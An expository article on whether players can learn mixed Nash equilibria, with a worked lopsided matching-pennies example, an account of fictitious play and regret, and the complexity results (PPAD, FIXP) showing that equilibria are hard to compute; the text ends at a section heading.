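# Learning and Nash equilibria that are mixed or hard to compute

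## Mixed equilibria and what it means to learn one

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. A finite game has a set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player's best reply is the action with the highest payoff against what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash introduced the idea around 1950, and economists, biologists and computer scientists have since used it to study how firms set prices, how animals contest territory and how a poker program should bet.

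A common account is that players reach an equilibrium by playing the game repeatedly and adjusting their strategies. This is convincing for some games, but much less so for those where every equilibrium requires the players to randomise, or where no known method finds an equilibrium quickly in general.

Matching pennies is a simple example of the difficulty. Two players, Row and Column, each lay down a coin. Row wins Column's coin if the two match, and Column wins Row's if they differ. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. Suppose both show heads. Column would do better by switching to tails. Row would then switch to tails, Column back to heads, and Row back to heads, which returns them to where they started. This loop, called a best-reply cycle, passes through all four outcomes, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning one in which each player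 settles on a single action.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. If each player tosses their coin fairly, the other breaks even on average whatever they do, so neither can gain by changing. In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, Nash gave a first proof that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, and Nash (1951) improved the proof.

### A worked example

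A lopsided version of matching pennies shows something that the symmetric game hides. Row earns 3 if both play heads, 1 if both play tails and 0 otherwise, while Column earns 1 on a mismatch and 0 otherwise. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays heads | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The payoffs no longer sum to a constant, so this is a general-sum game. The best replies cycle as before, so there is again no pure equilibrium. There is also no equilibrium in which only one player mixes. If Row always played heads, Column's only best reply would be tails, and Row would then want to switch.

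So both must mix. Let *p* be the probability that Row plays heads and *q* the probability that Column does. Row expects 3*q* from heads and 1 − *q* from tails. If one action had a higher expected payoff, Row would always play it, so Row mixes only if 3*q* = 1 − *q*, which gives *q* = 1/4. Column expects 1 − *p* from heads and *p* from tails, which are equal only at *p* = 1/2. In the only equilibrium, Row plays heads half the time and Column a quarter of the time. Row earns 3/4 a round on average and Column 1/2.

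In this equilibrium, each player's mix depends only on the other player's payoffs. If Row's prize for matching on heads rises from 3 to 9, the equation for *q*, Column's probability of playing heads, becomes 9*q* = 1 − *q*. So *q* falls to 1/10, while Row still plays heads exactly half the time. Most people find this odd at first, and people in laboratory experiments tend to shift toward the action with the larger prize instead.

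### Why nothing holds the players in place

If Column plays heads a quarter of the time, Row gets 3/4 from heads and 3/4 from tails, and therefore 3/4 from any mixture of the two. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, prove more generally that a set of mixed strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every action a player uses with positive probability is a best reply to the other players' strategies. In equilibrium, a player who mixes is therefore indifferent among the actions in the mixture and has no reason of their own to keep to the equilibrium proportions.

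A player who uses the wrong mix is punished only through the other player's response. If Row plays heads 90% of the time, Row's average earnings don't change until Column notices. Once Column switches to playing tails every round, Column earns an average of 0.9 per round and Row earns 0.1. The equilibrium depends on the threat of this response, which neither player experiences while both play their equilibrium mixes.

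The problem gets worse when players have to estimate each other's behaviour. If Row thinks Column plays heads 26% of the time, Row expects 0.78 from heads and 0.74 from tails, and so always plays heads. If the estimate is 24%, Row always plays tails. Row is willing to mix only if the estimate is exactly one quarter, and then heads and tails have the same expected payoff, so any mix is as good as any other. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, conclude that something other than payoff-maximisation has to bring players to the exact equilibrium proportions, and they see no natural candidate in their basic model.

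A strict equilibrium, where each player has exactly one best reply, has no such weakness. A player who deviates immediately gets a lower payoff, and small estimation errors don't change anyone's best reply. Every strict equilibrium is pure, because a player who mixes has at least two best replies.

### Four readings of a mixed strategy

How serious the indifference problem is depends on how one interprets the probabilities. The literal interpretation is that players randomise on purpose, with a coin or a mental equivalent. Reaching the equilibrium would then mean that the probabilities players use in each round approach 1/2 and 1/4, and an observer would see no pattern in their choices from one round to the next. Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that this captures why people randomise. Tax authorities audit at random, but they want taxpayers to know the policy, and they are not indifferent to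 the audit rate. A child playing matching pennies is mostly guessing what the other child will do, or trying to mislead them. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, had already argued that game theorists' usual account of a "strategy" does not fit how they apply the term, and that this causes confusion.

In 1973 John Harsanyi offered a way round indifference, now known as purification. Suppose the payoffs in the table leave out small private inclinations, represented by a bonus each player gets for playing heads. Each player's bonus is drawn afresh every round from between −0.1 and +0.1, with all values equally likely, and only that player sees it. Each player now has a strict preference almost every time and never tosses a coin. Both players have a cut-off and play heads whenever their bonus exceeds it. When the cut-offs are best replies to each other, Row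 plays heads about 52.5% of the time and Column about 25.1%. With bonuses a tenth of that size, the figures are 50.25% and just over 25%. As the bonuses shrink towards zero, the figures approach the mixed equilibrium, and Harsanyi proved that the same construction works for almost all finite games. The players therefore have to learn a pair of cut-offs. In *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria*, Ellison and Fudenberg studied whether they do so in large populations of slightly different players, and found that learning justifies a mixed equilibrium only sometimes.

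A related idea is that each player's choice depends on private signals that don't affect payoffs, such as mood. Osborne and Rubinstein consider this fragile because, if a manager's pricing depends on what the manager ate for breakfast, a rise in the price of eggs can destabilize the market.

A mixed strategy can also be interpreted as what the other players conjecture about someone who may simply pick an action, as Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) do in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*. They show that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other conjectures. Learning then succeeds when Row comes to expect heads from Column with probability 1/4 and Column comes to expect heads from Row with probability 1/2, whatever they actually play. As Osborne and Rubinstein point out, this forecasts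 behaviour only weakly, since any best reply to the conjectures is allowed. In the lopsided game every action is a best reply, so the conjectures rule out nothing. The interpretation also suits a game played once better than a long series, in which a Row who watches Column play tails a hundred times running can hardly go on expecting heads a quarter of the time.

Nash suggested reading the probabilities as shares of a population. Imagine many Row players and many Column players, paired at random, where half of the Row players and a quarter of the Column players always play heads. Each individual is predictable even though the population is mixed. The population reaches equilibrium when the shares settle at those values, which requires some process, such as imitation of the more successful players, to move them there and keep them there. *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability*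 (2011) shows that some equilibria have no counterpart of this kind when the population is finite.

### Learning, and two ways to converge

In this literature, learning means following a rule that uses the history of play to choose a strategy for the next round. The players may be people, firms or programs; in self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Researchers often require the rule to be uncoupled, which means that a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoffs. So and Ma (2025) observe in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* that uncoupled rules involve a kind of selfishness, because players who do not know what others want cannot set out to help or hurt them.

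The oldest such rule is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951 as a way to compute equilibria. Each player uses the proportions of the opponent's past actions as a forecast for the next round and plays a best reply to it. The rule is short-sighted. Fudenberg and Kreps give a game in which a Row who plays a best reply in every round ends up with a payoff of 2, while a Row who keeps playing an inferior action gets 3, because a fictitious-play opponent learns to respond to that action. They call short-sighted play between repeated opponents "fairly unsavory" and defend short-sighted play mainly for large populations, where nobody expects to meet the same opponent again soon.

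Fictitious play stays at a strict equilibrium for good once the players hit on it. In the lopsided matching pennies game they have none to hit on. Let each player begin as though they had already seen half a heads and one tails from the other, and follow the rule by hand:

| Round | Row's share of heads so far | Column's share of heads so far | Actions in this round (Row, Column) | Rounds since Row last switched |
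|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 72% | 24% | heads, tails | 13 |
| 40 | 45% | 25% | tails, heads | 15 |
| 61 | 64% | 25% | heads, tails | 21 |
| 84 | 46% | 25% | tails, heads | 23 |
| 113 | 60% | 25% | heads, tails | 29 |
| 144 | 47% | 25% | tails, heads | 31 |

The shares approach 1/2 and 1/4, with swings that narrow slowly. But neither player mixes in any round, and the runs of the same action get longer. Row switches only seven times in 144 rounds, so an onlooker who always guessed that Row would repeat the previous action would be right 136 times out of 143.

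The shares are a time average of strategies or actions over all rounds so far. Day-to-day play, which the technical literature calls the last iterate, means the strategies in use at a given moment. The time average can converge while day-to-day play does not, and much of the disagreement over whether players "learn" mixed equilibria arises because researchers use "learn" to mean different things. In *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015) say that players learn in a weak sense if the time average converges and in a strong sense if period-by-period play converges.

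On the belief reading, the table is not a problem, because Row's forecast of Column does converge, and the forecast is the equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps accept this only if players fail to notice the cycles, and they give an example in which that is hard to believe. Two players each choose A or B. If they choose alike, both get nothing; if they differ, whoever chose A gets 2 and whoever chose B gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each plays A two-thirds of the time and earns 2/3 a round on average. Suppose both follow fictitious play from the same starting counts, picked so that ties never occur. Because their situations are identical, they always choose alike, and they fall into repeating A, A, B. Their forecasts become more accurate as the proportions of A and B converge to the equilibrium's two-thirds and one-third, but both players earn zero in every round.

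Fudenberg and Kreps concede that this lockstep needs finely tuned payoffs when each player has only two actions, but they conjecture that larger games have examples that don't need such tuning. Their basic objection, that players who jump between pure actions have not learned to play a mixed strategy, does not depend on this conjecture. They therefore require intended behaviour, meaning the probabilities players use in each round, to converge. Under that standard, only Nash equilibria can be limits, provided that forecasts come to match observed frequencies and choices come close to best replies. For any Nash equilibrium, there are learning rules that meet these conditions and converge to it with probability as close to one as desired. The indifference problem remains, however, in the question of why players would adopt those particular rules.

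### Distance from equilibrium, and regret

Exact convergence is a demanding standard, so researchers mostly measure how far players are from equilibrium. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than a stated small amount by deviating alone. If Row plays heads half the time and Column plays heads 26% of the time, Row earns 0.76 on average and could earn 0.78 by always playing heads, while Column cannot gain by deviating. Their strategies therefore form an equilibrium to within 0.02. This figure is in units of payoff and means little unless the range of payoffs is also given.

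The exploitability of a single strategy is how much more a best-replying opponent earns against it than in equilibrium. If Row plays heads 60% of the time, Column can earn 0.6 instead of 0.5, so the exploitability is 0.1. In a zero-sum game, Row would lose exactly what Column gains, but in the lopsided game Row's earnings fall by 0.35, from 0.75 to 0.4. Outside zero-sum games, exploitability is therefore a poor guide to how much a player loses by making a mistake.

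Regret needs no reference to equilibrium at all. It is the shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight. Write $v_t(a)$ for what action *a* would have paid in round *t*, and $a_t$ for the action the player actually chose. Average regret after *n* rounds is then

$$\max_a \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(v_t(a) - v_t(a_t)\bigr).$$

Over the 144 rounds of fictitious play above, Row collected 104 and would have collected 108 by always playing heads, so Row's average regret is 4/144, or about 0.03. Column's happens to be the same. For the pair stuck on A, A, B, average regret is 2/3 and never shrinks.

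A no-regret learning rule drives average regret to zero whatever the opponents do. Fictitious play does not do this, and Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a short proof that no deterministic rule can. An adversary who can predict the rule's choice can make that action worthless in every round. Randomising can avoid this problem. The standard example is multiplicative weights, which gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its total past payoff and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. With *k* actions and payoffs between 0 and *h*, a suitably tuned version keeps expected average regret after *n* rounds below $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$. For Row in the lopsided game, this bound is about 0.05 after 10,000 rounds. Multiplicative weights belongs to the follow the regularised leader family, whose members favour actions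 with high past payoffs and use a penalty to smooth the choice.

Low regret leads to a looser kind of equilibrium, in which players' actions may be correlated. Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known joint distribution and privately tells each player their part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player does best to follow the recommendation they hear. Osborne and Rubinstein give a game with payoffs, Row's first, of 6 and 6 for (top, left), 2 and 7 for (top, right), 7 and 2 for (bottom, left), and 0 and 0 for (bottom, right). If the mediator draws each of the three outcomes with nonzero payoffs with probability 1/3, Row expects 4 from obeying "top" and 3.5 from switching, and gets 7 from obeying "bottom" and 6 from switching. Each player averages 5, compared with 4⅔ in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

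A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than a correlated equilibrium. It requires only that each player does at least as well by following the mediator as by committing to one fixed action before hearing a recommendation. For example, a mediator in rock-paper-scissors might choose evenly among the six outcomes that are not ties. Following the mediator gives each player an average payoff of zero, and no fixed action does better, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent has paper or scissors and would gain by switching to scissors, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

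Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hartline shows that players have no regret exactly when the joint frequencies of their play form a coarse correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibrium corresponds to having no swap regret, which means that a player could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Hartline also remarks that in two-player zero-sum games all these notions coincide with Nash equilibrium. This holds for each player's own frequencies but not for the joint distribution. In the tie-free rock-paper-scissors example, each player uses each action one-third of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, but the joint distribution is different.

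In the lopsided matching pennies game, the looser notions of equilibrium allow only the Nash equilibrium. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the joint frequencies of heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails, with Row's action first. No regret for Row requires 3*a* ≥ *b* and *d* ≥ 3*c*; for Column it requires *c* ≥ *a* and *b* ≥ *d*. Together these give 3*a* ≥ *b* ≥ *d* ≥ 3*c* ≥ 3*a*, so they must all be equalities, and the frequencies must be 1/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 3/8, which are those of the Nash equilibrium. The average joint play of any two no-regret learners therefore converges to it in this game, even though the regret bound doesn't limit how far their strategies swing from round to round.

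## Proofs that equilibria are hard to compute

Two short equations were enough to solve the lopsided matching pennies game because both players had to use both actions. In a larger game, nobody knows in advance which actions the players will use. Given a guess at the set of actions each of two players uses, a computer can quickly check for an equilibrium with those sets by solving linear equations and inequalities. But if each player has 20 actions, there are 1,048,575 possible sets per player and about 1.1 trillion pairs of sets to check. Giving each player one more action roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

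Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. They call this polynomial time, and P is the class of problems with such an algorithm. Trying every pair of sets takes exponential time. For half a century after Nash's theorem, nobody knew whether an equilibrium could always be found in polynomial time. Proofs from the mid-2000s onwards make this very unlikely. This matters for learning because a learning rule is also a computation, which the players carry out together.

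### Why NP-hardness does not fit

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP, and hardly anyone expects such algorithms to exist. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is a reduction, a quick translation of every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one.

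An equilibrium is also easy to check, but the usual proof of hardness fails because an equilibrium always exists. Suppose someone could translate every formula into a game whose equilibria revealed whether the formula has a solution. A formula with no solution would still produce a game with an equilibrium, and that equilibrium would serve as a short proof that the formula has no solution. Complexity theorists think it almost as unlikely as P = NP that every unsatisfiable formula has such a proof. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou remark in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that NP-complete problems seem to get much of their difficulty from the possibility that no solution exists.

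Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou therefore defined a separate class in the 1980s for search problems that always have a solution. That class has no known hardest problem to reduce from, so Papadimitriou sorted its members into smaller classes by the kind of argument that proves a solution exists. One of these is PPAD.

### The end-of-the-line problem

PPAD is based on a fact about networks of arrows. If every node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, the network consists of separate paths and loops. A node with an arrow out and none in must be the start of a path, and a finite path has another end.

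In the "end of the line" problem, the nodes are all $2^n$ strings of *n* bits. Such a network is too large to write out, so the input is a pair of small circuits. One gives a candidate successor for each node and the other a candidate predecessor, and an arrow runs from *x* to *y* when the first circuit gives *y* for *x* and the second gives *x* for *y*. The string of all zeros starts a path. The task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends. Following the arrows from the all-zeros string always works, but if *n* is 100 and the path visits every node, a computer that takes a billion steps a second will need about 40 trillion years.

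PPAD contains every search problem that translates into End of the Line. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if End of the Line also translates into it, so a fast algorithm for either one would give a fast algorithm for the other.

Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems are hard. A fast algorithm would have to skip along exponentially long paths defined by arbitrary circuits, and nobody has found one despite decades of attempts. In 1989 Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved an exponential lower bound for a closely related problem, but only for algorithms that can do nothing with the function except evaluate it. An algorithm that also used the circuit's structure might do better. PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness, because PPAD problems are easy if P = NP and could be easy even if P and NP differ.

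### Paths that lead to equilibria

In 1964 Lemke and Howson published an algorithm that finds an equilibrium of a two-player game by following a path of this kind. We can picture the path by giving Row a bonus *b* for playing heads in the lopsided game. If *b* is large, Row plays heads, Column replies with tails, and that is the only equilibrium. As the bonus falls, nothing changes until *b* = 1, when Row, facing tails, gets 1 from either action. The bonus then stays at 1 while Row's probability of heads falls from 1 to 1/2, at which point Column becomes indifferent too. After that, the bonus falls again while Column's probability of heads, *q*, rises to keep Row indifferent, which requires 3*q* + *b* = 1 − *q*, or *q* = (1 − *b*)/4. When the bonus reaches zero, *q* is 1/4 and the players are at the equilibrium of the original game.

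With more actions, the bonus sometimes has to rise again for a while before it can fall to zero. But if the payoffs contain no coincidental ties, exactly one way leads on from each corner of the route, where an action comes into use or drops out. The corners are the nodes of an end-of-the-line problem, and a short calculation finds the next corner or the previous one. Ends come in pairs, and every end except the game with the large bonus is an equilibrium, so a game without ties has an odd number of equilibria. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, trace the idea for PPAD to this algorithm. The route is exponentially long in some specially built games, though Daskalakis and colleagues say that the algorithm appears efficient in practice.

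With three or more players the equations stop being linear, and the path has to run through a fine grid instead. Nash's own proof used a function that moves probability towards actions that pay more than the player currently earns. If a player uses action *j* with probability $x_j$, that action pays $U_j$ against the others' strategies, and the player's average payoff is *U*, the new probability is

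$$\frac{x_j + \max(0,\,U_j - U)}{1 + \sum_k \max(0,\,U_k - U)}.$$

In the lopsided game with both players at 50%, Row's average payoff is 1.5 from heads, 0.5 from tails and 1 overall, so the function raises Row's probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Strategies that the function leaves unchanged are an equilibrium, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some exist. To find them approximately, Daskalakis and colleagues divide the space of strategies into tiny cells and label each corner of a cell with the action whose probability the function lowers most. If a cell's labels include every action of some player, the function moves its corners in conflicting directions. It can then barely move any of them, so every point in the cell is an approximate equilibrium. Starting from a known cell, a fixed rule for moving from cell to cell leads to one of these cells.

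### Building a circuit out of players

So finding an approximate equilibrium is no harder than the end-of-the-line problem. To show that it is no easier, Daskalakis and colleagues turn an arbitrary end-of-the-line problem into a game. They first draw the network inside a cube and define a function from the cube to itself whose approximate fixed points lie only at the ends of paths. They then take an arithmetic circuit that computes this function and build it out of players. Each player has two actions, stop and go, and the probability of going represents a number between 0 and 1.

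Multiplication takes four players, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. Write *X*, *Y* and *Z* for the probabilities that *x*, *y* and *z* go. Player *w* earns 1 for stopping if *x* and *y* both go, and 1 for going if *z* goes, so *w* expects *XY* from stopping and *Z* from going. Player *z* earns 1 for doing the opposite of *w*. If *Z* were larger than *XY*, *w* would always go and *z* would always stop, so *Z* would be 0, which can't be larger than *XY*. If *Z* were smaller than *XY*, *w* would always stop and *z* would always go, so *Z* would be 1, which can't be smaller than *XY*. In equilibrium, then, *Z* must equal *XY*. The construction uses the same odd feature of mixed equilibria as the lopsided game: one player's mix is whatever makes another player indifferent.

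Other payoffs make players add or compare numbers. Three players hold the coordinates of a point in the cube, chains of further players compute the function at that point, and a last set of payoffs makes the first three match the result. In any equilibrium, the first three players therefore hold the coordinates of a fixed point, which reveals an end of a path. A player who compares two equal numbers may do anything, and no design can avoid this, because a comparison that was reliable at equality would make it possible to build a game with no equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore compute the function at many neighbouring points and average the answers, so that a few faulty comparisons have little effect.

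The resulting game has many players, each affected by only a few others. The last step replaces them with three "lawyers", so the proof holds for three-player games. Each lawyer represents a group of players who do not interact with one another, and picks one client and an action for that client. To keep the lawyers from favouring clients with higher payoffs, the proof also has them play a high-stakes version of rock-paper-scissors, which makes them pick each client with almost equal probability.

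Many researchers expected the two-player problem to be easier. If the payoffs are fractions, a two-player game always has an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions, while some three-player games have none. Several earlier papers had conjectured that the two-player problem had a polynomial-time algorithm. But within months, Chen and Deng proved that it is also PPAD-complete. Chen and colleagues then showed that it stays PPAD-complete even when the task is only to find an equilibrium to within $n^{-c}$, where *n* is the number of actions and *c* is any fixed positive number.

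### Where the problem is easier, and where it is harder

Two-player zero-sum games are easy to solve because each player can plan for the worst case without working out the other's mix. Take Row's payoffs from the lopsided game, but let Column lose whatever Row wins. Row chooses the probability of heads, *p*, that guarantees the largest expected payoff, *v*. Row gets 3*p* if Column plays heads and 1 − *p* if Column plays tails, so Row maximises *v* subject to 3*p* ≥ *v* and 1 − *p* ≥ *v*. The solution is *p* = 1/4 and *v* = 3/4. This is a linear programme, and it remains one with more actions, which add inequalities of the same form. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that a computer can solve linear programmes in polynomial time. The same plan fails in the original general-sum game because Column would respond to *p* = 1/4 by always playing heads, and Row would then want to do the same.

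The restriction to two players matters because any general-sum game becomes zero-sum if one adds a player who has a single action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other players' payoffs. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard as two-player general-sum ones.

Expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities, and this also matters. If each player instead picks a point in a box and the payoff is a curved function of both points, as in min-max optimisation, an equilibrium may not exist. Researchers then usually settle for a first-order equilibrium, in which a small move in any allowed direction gives no gain to a first approximation. This standard is weak, since a player who chooses *x* between −1 and 1 and earns $x^2$ meets it at *x* = 0, the worst choice available. Even so, *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani,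 Farina and colleagues, 2026) lists several results showing that such points are hard to find. Daskalakis and co-authors proved in 2021 that finding them is PPAD-hard when the players' constraints are coupled, meaning that one player's choice limits the other's. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) extended this to independent constraints, including boxes. The problem is hard even with quadratic payoffs, as Anagnostides and co-authors (2025) proved for symmetric solutions of symmetric problems and Bernasconi and co-authors (2026) proved for approximate solutions on an ordinary box.

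An exact equilibrium of a game with three or more players can't always be written as a list of fractions. Nash gave an example, a simplified three-player poker game with whole-number payoffs whose only equilibrium has irrational probabilities. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined the class FIXP for such cases. It contains problems that amount to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is complete for FIXP. PPAD corresponds to the part of FIXP in which the function is piecewise linear.

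The problem of finding an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating, is in PPAD. Such an equilibrium can be far from any exact one. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting always gains a player 0.01, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium to within 0.01, although the only exact equilibrium is mutual defection. Finding probabilities close to those of an exact equilibrium is apparently much harder. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that in three-player games, even if each probability can be off by nearly 1/2, this is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given number, a problem not known to be in NP.

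Finding an equilibrium becomes NP-hard when it must have a chosen property, because there may be no such equilibrium. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved this in 1989 for several properties, including a high total payoff. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later gave a simpler construction, which translates a formula into a game that always has a poor default equilibrium and has a better one only if the formula has a solution. According to *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023), even deciding whether some equilibrium of a two-player game uses a particular action is NP-hard. An analyst who is sure that players reach an equilibrium may therefore have no quick way to tell whether they could reach a good one.

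### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

If players only need to come close, the picture changes somewhat. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found in 2003 that every two-player game has a simple approximate equilibrium. Let all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and take an exact equilibrium. Draw *k* actions at random from each player's equilibrium mix, and let each player use the frequencies in their own sample instead of the true probabilities. Each action now earns slightly more or less than before, because the opponent's frequencies have changed a little. By a standard bound on sampling error, there is a positive chance that no action of either player has shifted by more than *ε*/2 as long as

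$$k > \frac{2\ln(4n)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Every action in a sample was a best reply before the change. Its payoff can have fallen by at most *ε*/2, and the payoff of any other action can have risen by at most *ε*/2, so no player can gain more than *ε* by deviating. Since this happens with positive probability, some pair of samples must have this property.

With *ε* = 0.1, samples of 1,659 are enough for 1,000 actions, and samples of about 3,040 are enough for a million. Trying all samples of that size therefore finds an approximate equilibrium in time $n^{O(\log n/\varepsilon^2)}$. The exponent grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so the running time is between polynomial and exponential, but the search is far too slow in practice at these sizes. The argument does show that approximate equilibria are easy to describe, so the difficulty of finding them doesn't come from a need for very precise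 probabilities.

Nobody is likely to find a polynomial-time algorithm here, though theorists instinctively expect one when they see a running time like this, as Tim Roughgarden writes in his lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018). In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016), Aviad Rubinstein showed that for some fixed *ε* the sampling method is essentially the best possible. His proof assumes the "exponential time hypothesis for PPAD", roughly that nobody can solve end of the line in much less than exponential time. (The Rubinstein of the previous section is the economist Ariel Rubinstein.)

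The earlier paper *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) reached a similar bound from a stronger conjecture, and it shows where the odd running time comes from. It starts with a hard game among many small players, *m* on each side, with two actions each. Two big players take one side each and divide it into blocks of √*m* small players. A big player's action is to choose one block and an action for everyone in it, so each big player has about $N = 2^{\sqrt{m}}$ actions. If the original game takes about $2^m$ steps to solve, that is $N^{\log_2 N}$ steps, since $\log_2 N$ is √*m*.

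The theorem establishes only that some such *ε* exists. Meanwhile, polynomial-time algorithms have achieved smaller values of *ε*. For 15 years the best guarantee was 0.3393, due to Tsaknakis and Spirakis. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) lowered it to 1/3, and *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095, in each case plus an arbitrarily small amount.

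These figures are fractions of the whole range of payoffs, so a pair of strategies can meet them and still be a very poor prediction. Suppose Row's payoffs in the lopsided game are divided by 3, so that they run from 0 to 1, and Row plays heads 92% of the time while Column always plays tails. Column can't do any better, but Row could gain 0.307 by always playing tails. That gain is just within the latest guarantee, though nobody would call this pair of strategies an equilibrium in an experiment.

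### From hard computation to slow learning

Suppose that some learning rule brought both players to within $n^{-c}$ of an equilibrium in every two-player game, in a polynomial number of rounds and with a polynomial amount of calculation per round. A program that used the rule to play both sides and then output the result would be a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem, which theorists doubt exists. The program has both payoff tables, so the argument covers coupled rules as well as uncoupled ones. Randomising doesn't help much, since the program would then be a fast randomised algorithm for PPAD, which theorists also doubt exists. Daskalakis and colleagues write that "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." Large numbers of traders don't help much because a million of them working in parallel can cut an exponential running time by at most a factor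 of a million.

The argument also explains why low regret guarantees only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in general. With 1,000 actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, multiplicative weights brings expected average regret below 0.1 in under 2,800 rounds, whatever the game. If a learning rule could guarantee a Nash equilibrium comparably fast in every general-sum game, every problem in PPAD could be solved efficiently.

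It is less clear how much we can learn about real players from these proofs. They concern the worst case, and the games in them are built to encode circuits. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Bárány, Vempala and Vetta that a computer can find an equilibrium of a random two-player game in polynomial time. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou found fast ways to approximate equilibria in games with many players and few actions where payoffs depend only on how many people choose each action, as in some models of traffic. Simulations could help show how often games outside the proofs are easy.

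Smoothed analysis measures how long an algorithm takes on average when an adversary picks the worst game and small random errors are then added to every payoff. The simplex method for linear programmes is fast by the same kind of measure, which helps to explain why it works well in practice despite terrible worst cases. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm for two-player equilibria is fast by this measure unless PPAD problems have fast randomised algorithms. So small changes to the payoffs probably don't reliably make hard games easy, although this doesn't mean that hard games are common.

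The argument also depends on PPAD being hard, which is unproved. Lower bounds on communication avoid that assumption. They limit how few bits two players can exchange to find an equilibrium when each knows only their own payoff table, even if they cooperate and have unlimited computing power. Sending a whole table takes about $n^2$ numbers. *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) points out that an exact equilibrium requires on the order of $n^2$ bits and asks whether an approximate one could take fewer. In *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016), Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved that for a small enough constant *ε* the players still need a number of bits that grows as a power of *n*. Mika Göös and Rubinstein raised this bound to almost $n^2$ in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018).

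These bounds carry over to uncoupled learning, where a player's rule cannot use the opponent's payoffs. If players see only each other's actions, a round with 1,000 actions each reveals about 20 bits, and they have no other source of information about those payoffs. To reach an approximate equilibrium in every game, they must therefore play for almost $n^2$ rounds in the worst case, which is close to the number of cells in the payoff table. For coarse correlated equilibrium, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $n$. This gap is proved unconditionally. But $n^2$ is still polynomial, so for two players the communication bound is much milder than the computational one. It also does not apply to players who know each other's payoffs.

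The bounds are higher for games with many players. Babichenko and Rubinstein showed that if each of *n* players has two actions, the communication needed grows exponentially with *n*, even if a small share of the players are allowed to be far from a best reply. Aviad Rubinstein proved that an algorithm that queries payoffs one at a time needs exponentially many queries. The payoff tables of such games are exponentially large, but a group of people who learn by experience only ever sees a tiny part of them.

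Defenders of equilibrium sometimes reply that "the players will eventually get there," as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras put it in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026). Computational hardness does not refute this, because a rule whose steps are each easy to compute might need exponentially many of them to converge. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that even such slow rules cannot always converge unless P = PPAD. Even if they are wrong, convergence that takes exponentially long is little use for predicting what people do in a few hundred rounds.

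These bounds do not constrain small games. Anyone can solve lopsided matching pennies on paper, and the two players using fictitious play who earned nothing round after round were in a game of the same size, so computational hardness cannot explain why they failed. An equilibrium that is easy to compute can still be hard to learn. A linear programme solves any two-player zero-sum game, but players who adjust to each other's last moves are not solving one, and whether their play settles down depends on the rule they follow.

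## Proofs that standard learning rules cycle or diverge

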